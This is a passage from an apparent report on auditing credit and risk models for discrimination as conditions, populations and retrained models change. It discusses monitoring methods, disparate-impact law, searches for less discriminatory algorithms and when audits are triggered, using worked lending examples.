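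Some software is meant to estimate a model's accuracy before outcomes arrive, using the model's own probabilities. This method fails when conditions change, which is when the auditor needs it. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers each a 90% chance of repaying, the software estimates 100 defaults. If a factory then closes and 200 of them default, the estimate stays at 100 until the outcomes arrive.

It helps to track outcomes that arrive sooner, such as a missed payment in the first 90 days, even though this is an imperfect guide to default. The auditor should compare loans at the same age, because defaults can appear early while full repayment takes the whole term. Mixing recent loans of different ages would make a group that has only just started borrowing seem better or worse than it is.

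How much each input contributed to a decision can be measured as soon as the decision is made. A model could begin to favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, leaving the group's approval rate unchanged. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) trains a second model to guess people's group from these contributions. If the guesses are better than chance, the first model is reaching its decisions differently for the two groups. This could be an early warning, though it would not show that anybody has been harmed.

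Waiting does not reveal whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A lender can approve a small random sample of people just below its cut-off and see how many repay. The lender loses money on those who don't, but this is the most direct way to find out whether the model has become too harsh on one group. It also gives the next model some training data that the current one did not select.

### Missing group labels and small groups

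An auditor without records of group membership can monitor gaps with imputed probabilities, but those can go out of date too. In the example at the start of this section, the true gap grew from 18 to 24 points as the groups moved apart. If the auditor still assumes that 80% of people in postcode A and 20% in postcode B belong to the first group, the weighted estimate stays at 18 points, because the approval rates in the two postcodes have not changed.

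The solution is to ask a small random sample of new applicants for their group each year and check the imputed probabilities against their answers. The auditor can delete each answer after using it, as with the probabilities, because a betting test needs only the current wealth and a few running totals.

Small groups are harder to monitor because splitting the data into reporting periods makes them even smaller. Davis and colleagues had 1.57 million cases to monitor but left out Native American patients and other small racial groups. Native American patients had about 290 operations per quarter, and at the average rate about seven of those patients would have had pneumonia. To be reliably detected in a single quarter, a difference in false warnings would have to be about 6 percentage points, but a difference in missed cases would have to be nearly 50. Over the whole ten years, the roughly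 260 expected pneumonia cases would be enough to detect a difference of about 8 points in missed cases, but too late for most of the patients.

Ferrara uses different tests for large and small groups, but some groups will still be too small to test. The report should list these groups, as it would in a one-off audit. The auditor can then collect their results over a longer period, combine data from several hospitals or lenders, or review individual cases by hand. If a group is small because the system has started turning its members away before they apply, the fall in applicants is itself a warning.

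### Finding groups that did not exist at the last audit

All these monitors track groups that the auditor has already listed. Suppose a lender releases a new version of its app that garbles the income field on old phones. The refusal rate for people with those phones, who make up 2% of applicants, rises from 20% to 40%. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, and the gaps by race and sex may hardly change. *KAISEN* points out that a clean audit can mean that no disparity exists, that the group was too small, or that the test examined the wrong features. A fixed list makes the last explanation more likely every year, as the product and its users change.

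The auditor therefore needs to repeat the search for unlisted groups, ideally after every model update, new input or change to the application form, and when the lender enters a new market. Between these events, the auditor should time searches by the number of decisions made. In the earlier calculation for 160 groups, a test needed about 330 members of a group to detect a rise in refusals from 20% to 30%. A lender with 5,000 applications a month receives 100 from a group that makes up 2% of applicants. If the auditor holds back a fifth of the data for testing, the test set gains 20 members of that group a month, so reaching 330 takes more than 16 months.

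It is faster to search one quarter's decisions and confirm the results on the next quarter's. If the search flags five groups, the auditor has to correct for only five tests, and each group needs about 200 members. The lender in this example would see that many in two months.

If an auditor runs four such searches a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. To control this, the auditor can start a separate bet on each flagged group, using only decisions made after the search. With up to ten groups under watch, raising the alarm threshold from $20 to $200 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. The auditor adds a group to the permanent list if its bet reaches $200.

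From the first day, the lender should save the extra details this search needs, such as the app version, because nobody can reconstruct them after complaints arrive.

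## Applying anti-discrimination concepts to systems that keep changing

A disparate-impact claim involves an identifiable practice, a comparison between groups, the defendant's justification and a less discriminatory alternative. US courts developed these concepts for diploma requirements and written tests, which an employer might keep for years. A company that retrains its model every quarter may replace it several times before anyone brings a claim, and its applicants will change too.

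Suppose a lender offers home-improvement loans, for which the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims. It retrains its model every January, April, July and October, and receives 400 applications a quarter from each of two racial groups. In January, 80% of the applicants in each group would repay. The model approves 80% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, so its approval rate for both groups is

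(0.80 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.30) = 70%

In February, a factory that mainly employs people from the second group closes. Only 60% of that group's applicants would now repay, so its approval rate falls to

(0.60 × 0.80) + (0.40 × 0.30) = 60%

A 10-point gap has opened even though the model has not changed. The error rates have not changed either, because the model still approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves the general result. If a group's repayment rate changes, but the data the model receives about its good borrowers and about its bad borrowers follow the same patterns as before, some fairness measures stay fixed for an unchanged model while others can drift.

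### Which version of the model is the practice?

The claimant has to show that the lender's practice, here its continued use of the model on people who applied after the factory closed, caused the disparity. Blaming the closure is a weak defence. In *Griggs*, the power company had to justify requiring a diploma even though it had not caused the unequal schooling that left fewer Black workers with one.

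The practice is harder to identify when the lender has used four models in a year. The table shows two possible years. In both, the lender approves 70% of the first group every quarter.

| | Gap in each quarter (points) | Largest quarterly gap, in standard errors | Gap over the whole year, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, steady gap | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| One bad version | 0, 12, 0, 0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

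If each version counts as a separate practice, the lender with the steady gap stays below the 1.96 threshold and has a defence every quarter, even though the same disparity recurs all year. If the whole year counts as one practice, three fair versions hide the bad one in the combined results. US employment law lets a claimant treat a process as a single practice when its elements cannot be separated, but a company can easily separate its models by date.

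An auditor should therefore test each version and the year as a whole. Both of these lenders would fail, even after the results are corrected for running five tests. A gap that recurs in every version probably comes from something the versions share, such as the training data, the outcome they predict or the approval cut-off. The retraining routine is then the practice to challenge.

### A comparison group that reacts to the lender

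Approval rates cover only people who applied, and a lender's decisions affect who applies. After the factory closes, the lender approves 240 of the second group's 400 applicants in a full quarter, or 60%. Suppose news of the refusals discourages 100 people from applying the following quarter, 90 of whom the lender would have refused. The lender then approves 230 of 300 applicants, or 77%, above the first group's 70%. The gap seems to have reversed, although ten fewer people in the second group got loans.

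The comparison group therefore has to include people whom the practice discourages. Meta's 2022 settlement with the US government over housing advertisements uses a broader group, the people eligible to see an ad. Guidehouse, which reviews Meta's figures, checks how Meta samples this group, estimates their race, and adds up potential and actual ad showings. A lender could similarly compare its borrowers with local homeowners, using up-to-date figures. This comparison is less precise because many homeowners never wanted a loan, but it would reveal that the second group had stopped applying.

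### How long a justification lasts

The lender can defend the gap in March by arguing that the closure made people less able to repay and that the model treats good borrowers in both groups alike. But retraining can make the gap unjustified later. Suppose the workers find new jobs by July. The April model learned from records in which they were missing payments, so it may keep refusing people from their neighbourhoods after their ability to repay has recovered. If the lender had kept the January model, the second group's approval rate would have returned to 70% as repayment recovered.

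The evidence for a justification also arrives late. If it takes a year to find out whether a borrower repays, the lender will have trained four more models before it knows how the January model's loans turned out. So the lender always has to justify its current model partly by predicting from the results of earlier ones.

Existing rules allow for validation going out of date but rarely specify when it does. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) quotes Federal Trade Commission guidance that encourages lenders to use data that are "periodically revalidated" but sets no interval. A 2024 settlement with the tenant-screening company SafeRent is more specific. Liu notes that it requires a third party to validate any new screening score before the company uses it. A similar rule would have triggered a review of the lender's April model, but not of the gap that opened in February.

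It would help if the lender wrote down, when it adopted each model, what evidence would show the model was no longer justified. For example, it could agree to review the model if borrowers from the second group missed fewer early payments than predicted for two quarters in a row.

### Searching among equally accurate models

Less discriminatory alternatives often exist because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people, which is called model multiplicity. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 40 applicants who would have repaid, and make the same decisions about everyone else. One wrongly refuses 10 from the first group and 30 from the second, while the other wrongly refuses 20 from each. They are equally accurate, but the second model's gap between the groups is 5 points smaller. Training involves random choices, such as which records to hold back for testing,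 so repeating it on the same data can produce many such models.

In a traditional claim, the claimant has to find a less discriminatory alternative, although the company has the data and the training program. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that a company should have to make a reasonable search for one before it uses a model, and that proof of this search should be part of its justification.

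In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about four million models on census and mortgage data to see what such a search could achieve. Selection-rate gaps often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5. But after about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point on average.

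They also propose a rule for deciding when to stop. The lender sets the smallest expected improvement that would justify the cost of training another model, then works out the most it can expect from one more. Suppose the best of 60 models has a gap of 3 points. If 5% of the models that the program can produce were better, the chance that 60 tries would miss them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The next model is therefore unlikely to have more than a 5% chance of being better. The gap can shrink by at most 3 points, so the expected gain is no more than

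0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points

The published rule uses a more conservative bound that stays valid no matter how often the lender checks. Following the rule often meant training tens of models more than necessary, but each cost only about $0.00004.

Hays and colleagues used samples of 3,000 people, far fewer than a large lender would have. Larger datasets tend to produce models that differ less from each other and cost more to train, so a real lender might gain less from searching. The rule also covers only the training procedure that the lender repeats. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests comparing different families of models before searching within one. A lender that uses a linear model can also search directly. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) does this with a program that minimises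 the gap while keeping error rates within fixed limits.

The computational difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model excuses a lender only for missing tiny improvements. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that finding this model is computationally intractable in general, even for a company that knows everything about its population. But it also proves that such a company could efficiently get as close to the least discriminatory model as it liked.

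### Gains that vanish on new data

A search picks the model with the smallest measured gap, but that gap may be small only by chance. Suppose all 60 candidates have a true gap of 6 points, and the lender tests each on a different sample of 400 people per group. Each measurement has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the candidate with the smallest measured gap will typically show no gap. Testing every candidate on the same people makes the errors more alike, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

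A model that looks fair in one test may not be fair in others. Black, Gillis and Hall call the practice of relying on such a result d-hacking, after p-hacking, which means running many analyses and reporting only the significant ones. They used four methods to train mortgage models to reduce the gap in approvals between men and women, and tested them on ten random divisions of the data. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20 points, about twice that of the other three methods, but in its best division the gap was 6.7 points and it looked like the fairest of the four. In another experiment, they trained models on one Boston county and applied them to a more rural area nearby, and the gap for logistic regression rose from 9 points to 31.

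When Laufer and colleagues chose the best of 100 decision trees for predicting income, its gap between groups on fresh data was still 4.5 points smaller than the average tree's. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the search produced no reliable improvement and found the model with the smallest gap on fresh data only about 1% of the time, no better than choosing at random. A company that searches honestly will therefore reject some models that later prove fairer, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing companies for this.

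The lender should choose a model on one sample and report its gap on another. The next quarter's applicants are a convenient second sample for approval rates, because the lender can measure those without waiting for repayment records.

Claimants can exploit chance too. Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd rule that approves every past applicant who repaid and everyone who has applied since launch. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and produces no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate, with a significantly smaller gap. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) proposes dividing the data into training and test sets many times and combining the results, so that one lucky division can't decide the outcome. *Identification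 and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a test for cases where outcomes are known for only some people, as in lending.

What counts as an alternative also depends on the date. Laufer and colleagues imagine a company that chooses between two seemingly equal models, then learns from data collected after launch that the other would have had a smaller gap. They argue that the company's original choice should be judged only on the data available at the time, but that all the data should inform what it does next. Retraining brings these two standards closer together. The lender could not have used February's and March's applications when it chose the January model, but it has them when it chooses the April one, so it can no longer say it lacked that data.

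The lender may also want to claim that an update reduced the gap. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows how such a claim can go wrong. If the old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of 5 points, a comparison using 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period measures an average increase of only 3 points, because random differences in either direction make the old model look unfair. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier, but it is still 2 points too low.

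The method of calculating the margin of error also matters. In 2,000 simulated audits, one common method gave 78 correct conclusions and 3 incorrect ones, and was otherwise inconclusive. Another method, with margins of the same width, gave 376 correct conclusions and 43 incorrect ones, including 13 false claims that updating had reduced the gap. An auditor who prefers the method that gives more definite answers may therefore be choosing the less reliable one.

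Choosing a model partly on the size of its racial gap could also be challenged in court. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender could reply that none of its candidate models uses race and that it compares only group totals. A court might still object that race influenced the lender's choice of model.

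### When rules require a fresh look

Liu observes that audit rules require audits on a schedule or when the system changes, and that none requires one because the market has changed. The table applies five such requirements to the lender, assuming that each covers the lender and that the lender completed its last assessment or report in January.

| Requirement | What prompts a fresh look | When it would reach the February gap |
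|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | A year since the last independent bias audit | The following January |
| EU AI Act: reassessment | A substantial modification of the system | Not while the model stays the same |
| EU AI Act: post-market monitoring | Continuous data collection, with no set trigger for a review | Whenever the provider's own plan calls for a review |
| Meta settlement | Four months since the last report | May |
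| Colorado's 2024 act, now repealed | Deployment, a year since the last assessment, or 90 days after a substantial modification | By the end of June if the April retraining counts as substantial, otherwise the following January |

The EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but it exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. Routine retraining could fall under that exemption, in which case discrimination that emerges in later models would have to be detected mainly through post-market monitoring.

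The Meta settlement has the shortest reporting interval and sets numerical targets. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* case page, Meta had to build a system to reduce differences between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it, and pay $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. The usefulness of frequent reports depends on the targets they measure progress against, so *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines the settlement's terms as well as the system.

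Colorado's act would have combined fixed dates with a trigger, but it never took effect. Businesses criticised it as too burdensome, and xAI sued to stop its enforcement. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement due to apply from 1 January 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a statement by a privacy advocacy group, lists what the replacement removed, including impact assessments, risk-management programmes and the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

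According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), companies will instead have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision, and explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days. People can ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. These rights could help someone whom the lender refused because of a mistake in their file. But an explanation of a single refusal would not reveal that a group's approval rate had fallen from 70% to 60%. One trigger survives, because developers must tell the companies that use their systems about material updates.

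### Audits triggered by change or by the calendar

Liu argues that audits should be timed to changes in the market, since fairness in Cook County's southern suburbs shifted while every assessed value stayed the same. The lender's February gap supports this. A full quarter of data, with 400 applicants from each group, has about an 85% chance of revealing a 10-point gap. An annual audit might not examine that data until the following January, and each quarter of delay means about 40 more refusals in the second group.

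Triggers can also save work when little has changed. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares ways of updating a model over nine years. The classifier scored 0.661 with regular retraining and 0.641 when it was updated only after detected drift, which took about a quarter of the work. This is only indirect evidence for audits, because the experiment tested model updates and measured overall accuracy, not gaps between groups.

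The case for fixed dates is that a trigger responds only to what somebody measures. Nobody can set a trigger for an unlisted group before discovering that group, and a change in how well the inputs predict repayment may not show until borrowers repay or default. The company also usually controls the measurements and could set the threshold too high. Outsiders can easily see when a company misses an annual deadline, but not when it ignores an internal alarm.

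Triggers also have less of an advantage when the gap is small. The lender would need about 1,370 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. Collecting that many takes ten months, so an annual audit would find the gap almost as soon.

It makes sense to keep the annual audit as a minimum and add audits triggered by large changes to the system. The auditor or regulator should set the thresholds, and the company should keep a dated record of every check, including those that did not trigger an audit. Otherwise the additional audits would depend entirely on the good faith of the company being audited.

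### When a label changes the people it describes

A system can change the population it classifies, just as an outside event like a factory closure can. Swisher applies Hacking's idea of interactive kinds to courts as well as to credit. If a risk tool labels a defendant high-risk, a judge may order detention before trial. The defendant may then lose their job and contact with family, which makes another offence more likely.

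Suppose 10% of a set of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate. The model labels them high-risk, the lender charges them more, and 14% default. If the model predicted 14%, it looks perfectly calibrated, and the next version will learn the same figure, even though the higher rate caused 4 of the 14 percentage points. If people in the second group get the label more often, the lender has partly created the difference in defaults that it uses to justify the gap.

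To measure this, an auditor needs a baseline that the model has not affected. The gap at launch is unsuitable if an earlier model was already setting interest rates. Running the old model on new applicants has the same problem, because those applicants may still be worse off because of earlier decisions. Ceross and Zhu acknowledge that this limits their own comparison, and note that measuring a model's causal effect requires further assumptions when its decisions alter later outcomes.

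Borrowers just either side of the high-risk cut-off are a better baseline, because they are almost alike except for the interest rate. If defaults jump from 10% to 14% at the cut-off, the higher rate is the likely cause. The lender could also offer the standard rate to a small random sample of high-risk applicants, which would measure the effect on people further from the cut-off. Neither method can correct for how other lenders have already affected the same people's finances.

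Hacking's idea does not imply that every prediction makes itself true. A refusal by one small lender may change very little. A label can also prevent the outcome it predicts, for instance if the lender gives high-risk borrowers more flexible payment dates and fewer of them default. People who never learn that a model rated them high-risk cannot come to see themselves that way because of the rating, although they still pay the higher rate.

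Swisher proposes that organisations assess a system's categories before using it. They would have to say what categories the system creates, how these relate to protected groups, and what consequences are foreseeable, including feedback loops and new kinds of disadvantage. The consequences are the hardest to assess in advance, so he suggests simulations or a limited launch.

A lender that retrains its model every quarter can also use each retraining to compare borrowers whom earlier versions labelled high-risk with similar borrowers just below the cut-off. If the labelled borrowers default more often, the lender should not treat all of their defaults as evidence that the label was right.
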